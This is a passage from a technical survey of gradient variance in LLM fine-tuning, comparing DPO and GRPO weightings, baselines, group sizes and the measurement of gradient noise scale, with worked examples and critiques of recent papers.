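For long responses, we can compare the variances roughly if we assume that the squared length of the score has average Q and is unrelated to the reward, and that the true gradient is small compared with the noise. Two samples without a baseline then have variance Q E[r²]/2, and the leave-one-out pair has variance Q Var(r). The leave-one-out pair is less noisy when the squared mean reward exceeds the variance of the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, this means a success rate above one half.

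With k responses per prompt, the same calculation lowers the threshold to a success rate of 1/k. This is consistent with published measurements. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimated gradients on 500 arithmetic questions for three variants of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With groups of 4 to 64 responses, the estimator without a baseline had the largest error in every case. With eight or more responses, the leave-one-out baseline did nearly as well as a baseline equal to the exact expected reward. The paper did not test pairs, where the rule predicts the least benefit.

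Pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing to the gradient. *SPEED-RL* (2025) points out that prompts with a pass rate of exactly 0% or 100% can be dropped without changing it. Resampling each remaining prompt until its two rewards differ does change the gradient, because it gives more relative weight to prompts that rarely produce mixed pairs. A prompt with a 10% success rate gives a mixed pair 18% of the time and one with a 50% success rate gives one half the time, but after resampling both contribute a mixed pair to every batch. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that among groups with mixed rewards, the group average overstates the expected reward on hard prompts and understates it on easy ones.

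### When the two scores are correlated

DPO's labels record only a comparison, so a reward offset cannot enter. The noise in the direction of its update comes from the score difference:

Var(s(w) − s(l)) = Var(s(w)) + Var(s(l)) − 2 Cov(s(w), s(l))

If the two scores each have variance V and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2V(1 − ρ). Any positive correlation makes the difference less noisy than if the scores were uncorrelated, but it is less noisy than a single score only if ρ exceeds one half.

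Sharing a prompt does not by itself correlate the two scores. When the current policy draws both responses independently, each score has mean zero given the prompt, so their inner product averages zero whichever response the judge prefers. The difference then has about twice the variance of one score. Variance also grows with response length. On-policy, each token's score has mean zero given the preceding text, so the variances of the token scores add. If the tokens are equally uncertain, the score of a 400-token response has about four times the variance of the score of a 100-token one.

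The scores are strongly correlated when the responses share much of their text, for example when one is an edited version of the other. Off-policy responses can also be correlated because they share a style that the policy finds unlikely, so both scores point towards that style. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the cosine similarity of their gradients soon became negative. Adding the same words after both labels made the similarity positive, and adding more words raised it further.

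For single-token responses with M equally likely candidates, their analysis gives a correlation of −1/(M − 1). With two candidates this is −1, as in the example with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. A pair that differs in one word can therefore have a small score difference overall even though the gradients at that word oppose each other. Lower variance doesn't help if the useful part of the difference shrinks equally, so the ratio of noise to signal is the quantity to compare between datasets.

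### How many labels does one pair need?

Suppose judges prefer y_1 to y_2 with probability 0.6. At the first step, a label for y_1 gives the coefficient +β/2 and a label for y_2 gives −β/2. The coefficient has mean 0.1β and standard deviation √(0.6 × 0.4) β, or about 0.49β. Averaging over n labels divides the standard deviation by √n, so it equals the mean at n = 0.24/0.01 = 24, whatever the value of β.

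At a later step the average coefficient is β(p − sigmoid(h)). The two possible coefficients still differ by β, so the standard deviation remains β√(p(1 − p)). The number of labels at which noise equals signal is

n = p(1 − p)/(p − sigmoid(h))²

| True preference p | Labels needed at h = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.525 | 399 |
| 0.6 | 24 |
| 0.73 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 |

As the model learns, the signal shrinks but the noise doesn't. For p = 0.6 the target is h = 0.41. The number of labels needed rises from 24 to about 95 by h = 0.2, and is infinite at the target. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) shows that REINFORCE can behave similarly. In structured problems, its noise-to-signal ratio can increase sharply, perhaps without limit, as the policy approaches the optimum. A learning rate that suits the first steps may therefore be too high for the last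 ones.

Collecting 24 labels for every pair would still usually be a mistake. Using n labels per pair reduces only the label term, to V_label/n, while adding new pairs also reduces the prompt and response terms. For a fixed total number of labels, the variance of the batch update is therefore lowest with one label per pair. Repeated labels are worthwhile only when new responses cost much more than judgements. If a judge model returns accurate probabilities, training can use the label-averaged update, which removes the label term.

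Nearly tied pairs are the least useful, because at p = 0.5 the signal is zero and the label noise is at its maximum. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a related bound, which shows that a prompt's DPO gradient is small if the preference probabilities vary little across its response pairs. On the UltraFeedback dataset with its original annotations, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave better results than training on all of them. The bound concerns the size of the gradient rather than its noise, but the training result is what one would expect if many of the other prompts contributed mostly noise.

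### The effective number of pairs

If the pairs in a batch have weights w_i = sigmoid(−βm_i), the effective number of pairs is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective number of pairs, n_eff, equals the actual number when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one pair dominates. If the score differences have equal variance and are uncorrelated with one another and with the weights, the weighted average has the same variance as a plain average over n_eff pairs. For example, four pairs might have margins of 0, 10, 20 and 50 nats.

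| β | Weights | n_eff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50, 0.48, 0.45, 0.38 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50, 0.27, 0.12, 0.007 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.007, 0.00005, 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 |

At the start of training all margins are zero, so n_eff equals the batch size at every β. It falls as the margins spread out, and falls sooner when β is large. A low value can be normal, because DPO is meant to give little weight to pairs it has fitted, but it means a batch of 64 may average out noise no better than a batch of 20. If response lengths vary widely, replacing w_i with the norm of the pair's full gradient is better, because a long response can dominate a batch even at a modest weight.

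### Measured variance in DPO training

Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, split the variance in a similar way. Write d for the score difference. If w and d are independent, the variance of their product is

E[w]² Var(d) + E[‖d‖²] Var(w)

and a batch of B pairs divides this by B. When the average of d is small compared with its spread, the first term's share of the total is n_eff divided by the number of pairs. For the four pairs above at β = 0.1, unequal weights therefore account for about 40% of the variance.

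One experiment trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback for one epoch with β = 0.1 and five random seeds, and recorded the gradient of each pair. The pairs were sorted into nine cells by prompt complexity, measured as the spread in perplexity among ten sampled responses, and by how clearly the two responses differed in quality. The variance of the gradient norm ranged from 1.82 × 10⁻⁴ to 9.85 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 5.4. It rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.2 from the simplest third of prompts to the most complex, and by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 across the quality scale.

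It is unclear whether similar quality within a pair raises or lowers the variance. The paper predicts more variance for such pairs, but the variance is highest in the column labelled "High PD", where PD stands for pairwise distinguishability. The labels may refer to difficulty ranks, which run the other way. The paper's explanation, that margins near zero make the weight swing between 0 and 1, is also doubtful, because at β = 0.1 a margin between −10 and 10 nats keeps the weight between 0.27 and 0.73. The figures also measure variance only in the gradient's length, not its direction, so they show which pairs have uneven gradients but not how noisy the batch update is.

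### Measured variance in REINFORCE-style training

Measurements of the full gradient variance are available for training with checkable answers. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, write the squared error of a leave-one-out update on B prompts with k responses each as

c_1/B + c_2/(Bk) + c_3/(Bk(k − 1))

Here c_1 is the noise from the choice of prompts, c_2 is the noise from the choice of responses, and c_3 is the noise from estimating the baseline. For the two-response policy with one prompt, c_1 and c_2 are zero and c_3 is 0.125, which gives the 0.0625 found above.

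They estimated the three constants at training step 150 on five tasks, using 3,200 prompts with 3,200 responses each. For DAPO-Math-17k, a set of competition problems, they used 640 of each. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and computed gradients for only the last four of 28 layers. Setting k = 2 in their formula gives the shares for pairs.

| Task | Prompts | Responses | Baseline |
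|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 12% | 46% | 42% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 3% | 48% | 49% |
| Prime factorisation | 2% | 51% | 47% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.3% | 52% | 48% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 0.2% | 52% | 48% |

Almost all the noise comes from sampling responses, and using a single other response as the baseline nearly doubles it. Cai names the small sample of two as a limit on DPO's performance. For the same total number of responses, pairs have 1.2 to 1.8 times the squared error of groups of the best size, which is about 4 responses for base conversion and 24 for DAPO-Math-17k. These figures apply only loosely to DPO, because its rewards come from comparisons and its responses usually come from another policy.

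Lower variance brought a modest gain in accuracy. When Gong and colleagues adapted the group size during training to minimise the error, a Qwen3 8B model averaged 45.1% over ten mathematics benchmarks, compared with between 40.8% and 44.5% for fixed group sizes from 4 to 64.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, measured this less directly on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained it on mathematics with eight responses per prompt and between 64 and 4,096 prompts per batch. If a gradient is mostly noise, its length should fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, which gives a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −0.468 from 64 to 1,024 prompts. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 multiplied the length by 0.82, whereas pure noise would have given 0.71.

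That last ratio suggests that the noise variance would equal the squared signal at about 3,700 prompts. The same estimate implies a slope of −0.46 over the smaller batches, close to the measured one. At 64 prompts, the noise variance would be almost 60 times the squared signal, yet runs with 64 to 1,024 prompts learned about equally well per response. Learning can therefore be steady even when updates are very noisy, if the learning rate suits them. The estimate is rough because the gradient lengths are medians from separate runs with different learning rates.

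### Measuring the variance of one's own run

The average squared length of a batch gradient is signal² + noise/B, where signal is the length of the true gradient and noise is the variance for a single pair. Measuring at two batch sizes gives two equations. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, a collection of such measurements, use the solution

noise = (|g_small|² − |g_big|²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big)

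signal² = (B_big |g_big|² − B_small |g_small|²) / (B_big − B_small)

The gradient noise scale is the noise divided by the squared signal. It is the batch size at which the noise remaining after averaging over the batch equals the squared signal. If the average squared length of the gradient is 101 for single pairs and 2.56 for batches of 64, the noise per pair is 100, the squared signal is 1 and the noise scale is 100 pairs.

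When training runs on several GPUs, each computes the gradient of its own share before they average, so both lengths are available at no extra cost. On one GPU, the following code does the same for a frozen checkpoint:

```
small, big = [], []
for batch in batches:                     # 64 pairs each, no optimiser step
    total, lengths = 0, []
    for pair in batch:
        g = grad(dpo_loss(pair))          # before clipping, dropout off
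        total = total + g
        lengths.append(squared_norm(g))
    small.append(mean(lengths))
    big.append(squared_norm(total / 64))

noise   = (mean(small) - mean(big)) / (1 - 1/64)
signal2 = (64 * mean(big) - mean(small)) / 63
scale   = noise / signal2
```

The averaging has to come before the division, because a ratio of two noisy numbers is unstable. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), which used the same batch sizes of 1 and 64, averaged over 4,096 batches. Aach and colleagues found that the noise scale of one language model changed by almost a factor of ten with the learning rate, so a value from one configuration does not apply to another. The noise scale also describes the raw gradient, whereas Adam rescales each component before taking the step.

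The total can then be split into its sources:

1. **Labels.** If a judge supplies a probability p for each pair, V_label is the average of p(1 − p)‖g‖²/sigmoid(−h)², where g is the pair's gradient and h the margin of its chosen response. This needs no further gradients.
2. **Prompts.** Take two pairs for the same prompt that share no response, and compute the inner product of their gradients. Subtract the average inner product for pairs from different prompts. The average difference is V_prompt.
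3. **Responses.** V_response is what remains of the noise.
4. **Weights.** Log n_eff for each batch alongside the mean pair weight.

A more obvious estimate of V_prompt, the variance of each prompt's average gradient, also includes response noise. It would be about 46 times too large on GSM8K with eight responses per prompt, according to Gong and colleagues' formula. Removing this bias can produce negative estimates when the true value is small, so a negative estimate means the variance is too small to measure with this sample. The signal-to-noise ratio in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) needs a similar correction. It is the squared length of the mean of eight gradients divided by their variance, and for independent gradients this ratio would average about 1/8 even with no signal.

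The best remedy depends on the source of the variance. If V_label dominates, using judge probabilities or removing near-ties will help more than training longer. If V_response dominates, the batch needs more pairs, and it matters little whether they come from new prompts. If n_eff has fallen far below the batch size while held-out quality is still improving, a larger batch restores the averaging without changing the target margin, whereas lowering β would change it.

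## Extending the match from pairs to groups: DPO and GRPO

DPO compares two responses to a prompt, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares a larger group. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, and developers now widely use it to train models on mathematics and code. Usually a program gives each response a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. With such rewards, a GRPO update is a sum of the same score differences that appear in DPO, one for each pair of a correct and an incorrect response. The two methods differ in how they weight these pairs.

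### From a group of rewards to an update

For each prompt, GRPO draws G responses (also called rollouts) from the current policy, often 8 or 16. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation, computed with a division by G. At the first step after sampling, the update for the prompt is

g = (1/G) Σ_i A_i s_i

The full algorithm also clips large changes and usually adds a KL penalty. The original version divides each response's score by the length of the response, in which case s_i/|y_i| replaces s_i in everything below.

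Subtracting the group mean is almost the same as using the leave-one-out baseline. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that r_i − μ is the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, a constant that the learning rate can absorb. The new step in GRPO is dividing by σ.

Now suppose that k of the G responses are correct. Then μ = k/G and σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Every correct response has the advantage √((G − k)/k), and every incorrect one has −√(k/(G − k)). With s̄₊ and s̄₋ for the mean scores of the correct and incorrect responses, the update is

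g = (k/G) √((G − k)/k) s̄₊ − ((G − k)/G) √(k/(G − k)) s̄₋ = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

because both coefficients equal √(k(G − k))/G. The update is therefore longest when half the responses are correct. It vanishes when all are correct or all are wrong, and programs skip such groups. Without the division by σ, the factor would be σ² instead of σ.

The difference between two means is also the average of all the individual differences, so

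g = σ/(k(G − k)) × Σ_i Σ_j (s_i − s_j)

where i runs over the correct responses and j over the incorrect ones. For example, if 2 of 8 responses are correct, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, and σ is 0.433. There are 12 pairs, each with a weight of 0.036. Each correct response belongs to six of them, which gives it a total coefficient of 0.217, or 1.73/8.

*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) derives the same double sum for the clipped objective. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* states the unclipped version as a theorem and places it beside the DPO gradient, whose weight for a pair is β sigmoid(−h). GRPO gives every pair in a group the same weight, while DPO gives more weight to pairs with a small or negative margin. Suppose a group has one correct response, with margins of 30 and −10 nats over two incorrect ones. At β = 0.1, the sigmoid factors in DPO's weights for these pairs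 are 0.05 and 0.73.

DPO and GRPO share a gradient direction for a single pair, but with several pairs they weight the score differences differently, so their summed gradients generally point in different directions. The paper nevertheless concludes that DPO keeps GRPO's direction while avoiding repeated sampling, although its own method still draws four rollouts per question from the current policy. In its ablation, DPO on whole trajectories did worse than Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for agents, on all four benchmarks, with 61.6% against 69.6% on Bamboogle and 30.0% against 40.0% on AIME 2024. DPO beat Flow-GRPO on three benchmarks only after the loss also compared intermediate steps, and on all four after reweighting. The DPO runs used only the best and worst of the four rollouts, so the ablation does not isolate the effect of the pair weights.

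### Two rollouts instead of sixteen

With two rollouts, one correct and one incorrect, σ is ½, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the GRPO update is ½(s₊ − s₋). Averaging the REINFORCE updates with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline gives the same result, as does DPO at a margin of zero with β = 1. The leave-one-out pair estimator also gives this update with the original rewards of 1 and 0.

Normalising any two unequal rewards gives +1 and −1, however far apart they are. Two-rollout GRPO therefore discards the size of the difference between graded rewards, as preference labels do.

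In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) proposed training GRPO with groups of two. They argued that GRPO works because it contrasts correct with incorrect responses, as DPO does, and that this reduces variance. Their explanation differs from the usual argument for large groups, which is that they estimate the baseline accurately.

The argument treats the incorrect response as a control variate, a noisy quantity that one subtracts from another to cancel the noise they share. Let g₊ and g₋ be the scores of a correct and an incorrect response, with correlation ρ, and subtract c times the latter:

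Var(g₊ − c g₋) = Var(g₊) + c² Var(g₋) − 2c Cov(g₊, g₋)

By the proposition, the subtraction does not increase the variance if the covariance is positive and c lies between 0 and 2 Cov(g₊, g₋)/Var(g₋). The variance is lowest at c = Cov(g₊, g₋)/Var(g₋), where it equals (1 − ρ²) Var(g₊).

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't explain GRPO. GRPO gives s̄₊ and s̄₋ equal and opposite coefficients, which fixes c at 1. With equal variances, this meets the condition only when ρ is at least ½. Wu, Ma and colleagues expect a correlation because the same model answers the same prompt, but they report no measurement of ρ. As with on-policy DPO pairs, sharing a prompt does not correlate the scores of independently drawn responses, so the subtraction adds variance.

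Their experimental results don't depend on this explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of 7,500 mathematics problems, the MATH training set and a random subset of DAPO-Math-17k. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH. They tested the models on MATH-500, AMC 2023, Minerva Math, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench. The table shows accuracy averaged over these five benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem.

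| Model and training set | Untrained | 2 rollouts | 16 rollouts | Hours, 2 and 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 and 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 and 9.3 |
| Distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 and 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, DAPO-Math subset | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 and 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, DAPO-Math subset | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 and 17.7 |

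Wu, Ma and colleagues report that training with two rollouts achieved 98.1% of the performance of training with sixteen, using 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. That performance includes accuracy the models already had before training. Two rollouts kept about 94% of the accuracy gain over the untrained models overall, and 85% for the distilled model.

Two rollouts gave lower accuracy than sixteen in all 15 comparisons with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but higher accuracy in six of the ten comparisons with the 7-billion-parameter model. The largest loss was on AIME 2025 in pass@32, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. Sixteen rollouts raised the distilled model's pass@32 from 42.8% to 56.4%, while two raised it only to 46.8%. AIME has 30 problems, so the gap is about three problems. On the same measure, the 7-billion-parameter model trained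 on MATH scored higher with two rollouts (38.9%) than with sixteen (34.2%), which suggests that single results on this benchmark are noisy.

The runs also differed in learning rate and number of steps. Each batch had 512 rollouts, from either 256 prompts with two rollouts each or 32 prompts with sixteen. Each run made ten passes over the problems, so the two-rollout runs took one eighth as many steps. Their learning rate was eight times as high. A fair test of group size would also need a sixteen-rollout run with the higher learning rate and the same total number of rollouts as the two-rollout runs. The experiment shows that the two-rollout recipe works nearly as well with one eighth as many rollouts, but not how much of that saving comes from the smaller groups. In another comparison, using groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 without the division by σ, the reward during training rose with the total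 number of rollouts.

On hard problems, most pairs contain no correct answer, which could make small groups fail. Wu, Ma and colleagues argue that eight visits to a problem with two rollouts each are at least as likely to produce a correct answer as one visit with sixteen, provided the model's success rate does not fall between visits. This argument assumes equal numbers of rollouts, but in the experiment each problem got 20 rollouts instead of 160. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer is 18% with 20 rollouts and 80% with 160. This difference may have contributed to the weaker results of the small models.

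On easy problems, most pairs are uninformative because both answers are correct. In a longer run on MATH, discarding these pairs and replacing them with new ones let the two-rollout version overtake the sixteen-rollout version in less time. The evidence for geometry problems with images and for code generation consists of training curves.

### A proof that DPO and GRPO are not equivalent

Gaikwad (2026) proves in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* that GRPO and DPO are not equivalent, although the subtitle of *It Takes Two* calls GRPO "secretly DPO". Gaikwad's algorithm, Opal, reduces a preference objective to a standard form and treats two objectives as equivalent if their forms match. One condition for having such a form is that the weight of a pair depends only on the prompt.

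GRPO violates this condition, as the following example shows. Four responses a, b, c and d have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The table gives the advantages of a and b in a group of only those two and in a group of all four.

| Group | Mean | σ | Advantage of a | Advantage of b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.8 | 0.2 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| a, b, c, d | 0.425 | 0.438 | +1.313 | +0.400 | 0.913 |

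Gaikwad uses 0.45 for σ and so prints 0.89 for the last difference, but this doesn't affect the proof. Adding c and d more than halves the difference between a and b, although neither a nor b has changed.

The advantage of b also changes sign, but this happens in DPO as well if one trains on every pair in the group, since b loses to a and beats c and d. The real difference from DPO is in the weight of a single pair. For arbitrary rewards, the GRPO update is

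g = 1/(G²σ) × Σ_{i<j} (r_i − r_j)(s_i − s_j)

Within a group, each pair's weight is proportional to its difference in reward. The factor 1/σ then rescales all the weights in the group, making them smaller when the rewards are more spread out. If the reward of d were −2 instead of −0.2, the scaled difference between a and b would fall further, to 0.34.

With the leave-one-out estimator, which Gaikwad also lists as group-dependent, two advantages differ by (r_a − r_b) G/(G − 1). This difference depends on the size of the group but not on the other rewards. So at a fixed group size, only the division by σ makes a pair's weight depend on the other responses.

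The two papers are compatible because *It Takes Two* concerns the directions from which an update is built, and Gaikwad concerns the weights on those directions. Gaikwad also counts two objectives as equivalent if they rank responses the same way, even if their gradients or stopping points differ. For example, Opal places conservative DPO in the same class as DPO, although with unanimous labels conservative DPO stops at a finite margin and DPO doesn't.

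### What each weighting optimises

For right-or-wrong rewards, we can work out which function of the success rate each weighting raises. Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt, which is the total probability of its correct responses. The average score of a correct response is

E[s₊] = Σ_{correct y} (π(y|x)/p) ∇ log π(y|x) = ∇p/p

The same calculation for incorrect responses, whose total probability is 1 − p, gives E[s₋] = −∇p/(1 − p). The average score difference is therefore

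E[s₊ − s₋] = ∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇p/(p(1 − p)) = ∇ log(p/(1 − p))

The average difference between the log-probability gradients of a correct and an incorrect on-policy response is the gradient of the log-odds of success. The training objective then depends on how prompts with different success rates are weighted.

When GRPO samples two random rollouts, they contain one success and one failure with probability 2p(1 − p), and the update is then ½(s₊ − s₋). The average update is 2p(1 − p) × ½ × ∇p/(p(1 − p)) = ∇p, so two-rollout GRPO follows the gradient of the success rate itself.

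As the group size G grows, σ approaches √(p(1 − p)), so the average update approaches ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Davis and Recht (2025) identified this function as GRPO's objective in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and showed that training only on correct samples raises log p. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves the arcsine result for exact values of the mean and standard deviation, and notes that finite groups add noise and sometimes contain only correct or only incorrect samples.

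A DPO dataset built from checked answers typically contains one correct and one incorrect response per prompt. At the first step every pair has the weight β/2, so the average update is (β/2) ∇ log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. This update raises the log-odds of success.

This result is consistent with the earlier one, that the first on-policy DPO step raises the win rate, because the two results assume different ways of choosing pairs. The earlier result assumed random pairs, with ties labelled at random. The contributions of tied pairs then cancel on average, and mixed pairs appear in proportion to p(1 − p), which leads to β∇p. Keeping exactly one mixed pair per prompt removes the factor p(1 − p) and so changes the objective.

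Suppose each prompt has a single parameter that controls its log-odds of success. The table gives the average update for easy and hard prompts, relative to that for a prompt with a success rate of one half.

| Success rate | Two random rollouts | GRPO, 8 rollouts | GRPO, very large group | One success, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1 |
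| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1 |

The values for eight rollouts use Bay and Yearick's formula for the exact average of σ over the possible numbers of correct responses. At this common group size, GRPO is closer to optimising the plain success rate than to optimising its arcsine transform, because the responses to a hard or easy prompt are often all wrong or all correct.

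A dataset with one mixed pair (one success and one failure) per prompt gives the same weight to a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time as to one it solves half the time. This helps if the rare successes show a method worth learning, but it also gives full weight to lucky guesses and to prompts with a wrong answer key. Prompts that the model already solves 99% of the time get the same weight too. Despite their equal weight, pairs differ in how many samples they take to collect, with an average of 3 at a success rate of 50%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%.

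By the same formula, a correct response alone gives an average update of ∇p/p, and subtracting the score of an incorrect one multiplies this by 1/(1 − p). If the two scores are independent and have equal variance, the subtraction also doubles the variance of the update. At p = ½ the average update doubles, so its square quadruples, which outweighs the added variance. At p = 0.05 the average update grows by only about 5%, while the variance still doubles.

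Small changes to the weights can therefore change the objective. Li, Lan and Qi write that the factor σ/(k(G − k)) can be omitted because all pairs share it. Pairs in the same group do share it, but it varies between groups with the number of correct responses. Omitting it weights all pairs equally, and their sum is then G(G − 1)∇p on average, so the objective becomes the success rate instead of its arcsine transform.

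The effect of replacing unanimous groups also depends on how they are replaced. If the program draws new responses to the same prompt until it gets a mixed pair, two-rollout GRPO raises the log-odds. If it fills the batch with other prompts instead, the relative weights of prompts do not change.

Bay and Yearick applied these formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems for which Llama 3.1 8B's success rates are known from 64 attempts each. Problems with success rates above 90% or below 10% receive 13.9% of the total gradient for the plain success rate and 24.7% for the arcsine transform. With eight rollouts, 44% of the groups would be unanimous and contribute nothing. Even with 64, 17% would be.

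They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, with one parameter per prompt and eight rollouts per group. In 150 steps, GRPO raised the mean success rate on the initially hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ, reached 0.88. Redrawing unanimous groups was even faster but took 3.5 times as many samples. If GRPO and Dr. GRPO used the same learning rate, part of the gap comes from step size, because σ is at most ½, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. The simulation also leaves out transfer between prompts, which a real model would have.

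### DPO-style weights inside a group

GRPO does not account for how well the policy already separates a particular correct response from a particular incorrect one. Two methods from 2026 add weights that, like DPO's, depend on this separation.

Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, keep the GRPO objective and add a DPO term built from the same rollouts. Every pair whose rewards differ by more than a threshold counts as a preference, and the added term is λ times the average of

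log sigmoid(β [(log-ratio of i)/|y_i| − (log-ratio of j)/|y_j|])

where i has the higher reward and each log-ratio compares the policy with the reference. The program adjusts λ during training to keep the term's share of the objective within a set range. The rewards combine correctness, format and calibrated confidence, so that two correct responses can still form a pair.

The method's actual addition to GRPO is that each response's coefficient depends on the policy's current log-ratios. Its stated motivation is that GRPO loses information by reducing the many comparisons in a group to one advantage per response. But a sum of score differences always reduces to one coefficient per response, including in the DPO term.

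The experiments used two Qwen2.5 models and a Gemma 3 model, trained on GSM8K with groups of eight answers per question. The table gives each model's share of correct answers on single attempts, first for GRPO and then for AMIR-GRPO.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.6%, 83.4% | 90.4%, 90.2% | 86.2%, 86.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8%, 2.1% | 4.2%, 5.8% | 3.7%, 5.8% |
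| AMC 2023 | 30.9%, 32.8% | 45.0%, 47.8% | 29.4%, 35.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 26.4%, 27.0% | 36.2%, 36.4% | 22.2%, 22.7% |
| LiveMathBench | 19.0%, 23.1% | 27.4%, 30.2% | 13.9%, 15.8% |

The Qwen models' accuracy fell slightly on GSM8K, the benchmark that matches the training data. Accuracy rose on all the other benchmarks, including two not in the table, but some of the gains amount to only a few more correct answers. With eight attempts at each of 30 problems, the rise on AIME from 0.8% to 2.1% is an increase from two correct answers to five. Yari and Koto also report that 8.8% of the solvable AMC problems were solved by the AMIR-GRPO version of the 3-billion-parameter model but not by the GRPO or untrained version. The percentages in that comparison imply 34 solvable problems, so 8.8% is three problems.

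The clearest effect is on the gap in average log-probability per token between correct and incorrect responses, which was 2.7 times as large as with GRPO for the Gemma model on LiveMathBench. The best β differed between models and benchmarks.

ConSPO, the method of *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026), replaces the GRPO objective altogether. It scores each response by u, its average log-probability per token, and compares each correct response with all n incorrect ones in its group. For correct response i, the objective is

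τ log [exp(u_i/τ) / (exp(u_i/τ) + Σ_j exp(u_j/τ))]

averaged over the correct responses, where τ is a temperature. With one correct and one incorrect response, the coefficient of the pair is sigmoid(−(u₊ − u₋)/τ). This is the DPO pair weight with 1/τ in place of β and log-probability per token in place of the log-ratio, so there is no reference policy. With several incorrect responses, those with higher log-probability get a larger share of the negative weight. ConSPO also subtracts a small margin from u_i, which grows from zero to 0.01 during training.

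A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ConSPO averaged 44.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.0% with GRPO and 42.8% with the best of six other methods. ConSPO also scored higher than GRPO on a distilled Qwen 7B model (57.5% against 55.1%), a distilled Llama 8B model (51.8% against 49.1%) and Qwen3 4B Base (34.0% against 30.3%). On Llama 3.2 3B, which was tested on four benchmarks, ConSPO scored 29.2% and GRPO 27.4%. Each figure is the best result among checkpoints evaluated every 100 steps, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than a single final model would.

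The largest drop in the ablation, from 44.4% to 42.7%, came from replacing the objective above with a linear difference between correct and incorrect scores. The paper attributes the drop to the loss of score-dependent weights, but its settings make this doubtful. The temperature τ was 10 and u is an average per token, so even if two incorrect responses differed by 1 nat per token, a large gap for samples from one model, their weights would differ by only about 10%. Training was also less stable in the paper's parameter study when τ was too small, which is when the weights would depend strongly on the scores.

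A more likely explanation is how much weight each group gets. When τ is large, the ConSPO update is close to the difference between the mean length-normalised scores multiplied by n/(n + 1), whereas GRPO multiplies by σ. In a group of eight, n/(n + 1) is 0.88 with one correct response and 0.80 with four, while σ is 0.33 and 0.5. ConSPO therefore gives hard prompts more weight relative to medium ones than GRPO does, which moves it towards the log-odds objective of a DPO dataset. If the linear version in the ablation kept GRPO's factor σ, the ablation changed this weighting too.

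At a temperature of 10, a margin of 0.01 changes the coefficients by less than 0.1%, yet removing the margin lowered the reported average score by 0.3 points, and holding it fixed lowered the score by 0.5. Differences of that size between methods are therefore probably noise, but the gap of 4.4 points between ConSPO and GRPO is much larger.

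## Training on responses the model did not generate

DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset of response pairs, so its updates are off-policy from the second step at the latest. Off-policy data harms DPO much less than REINFORCE because DPO minimises a supervised loss.

### Importance ratios and response length

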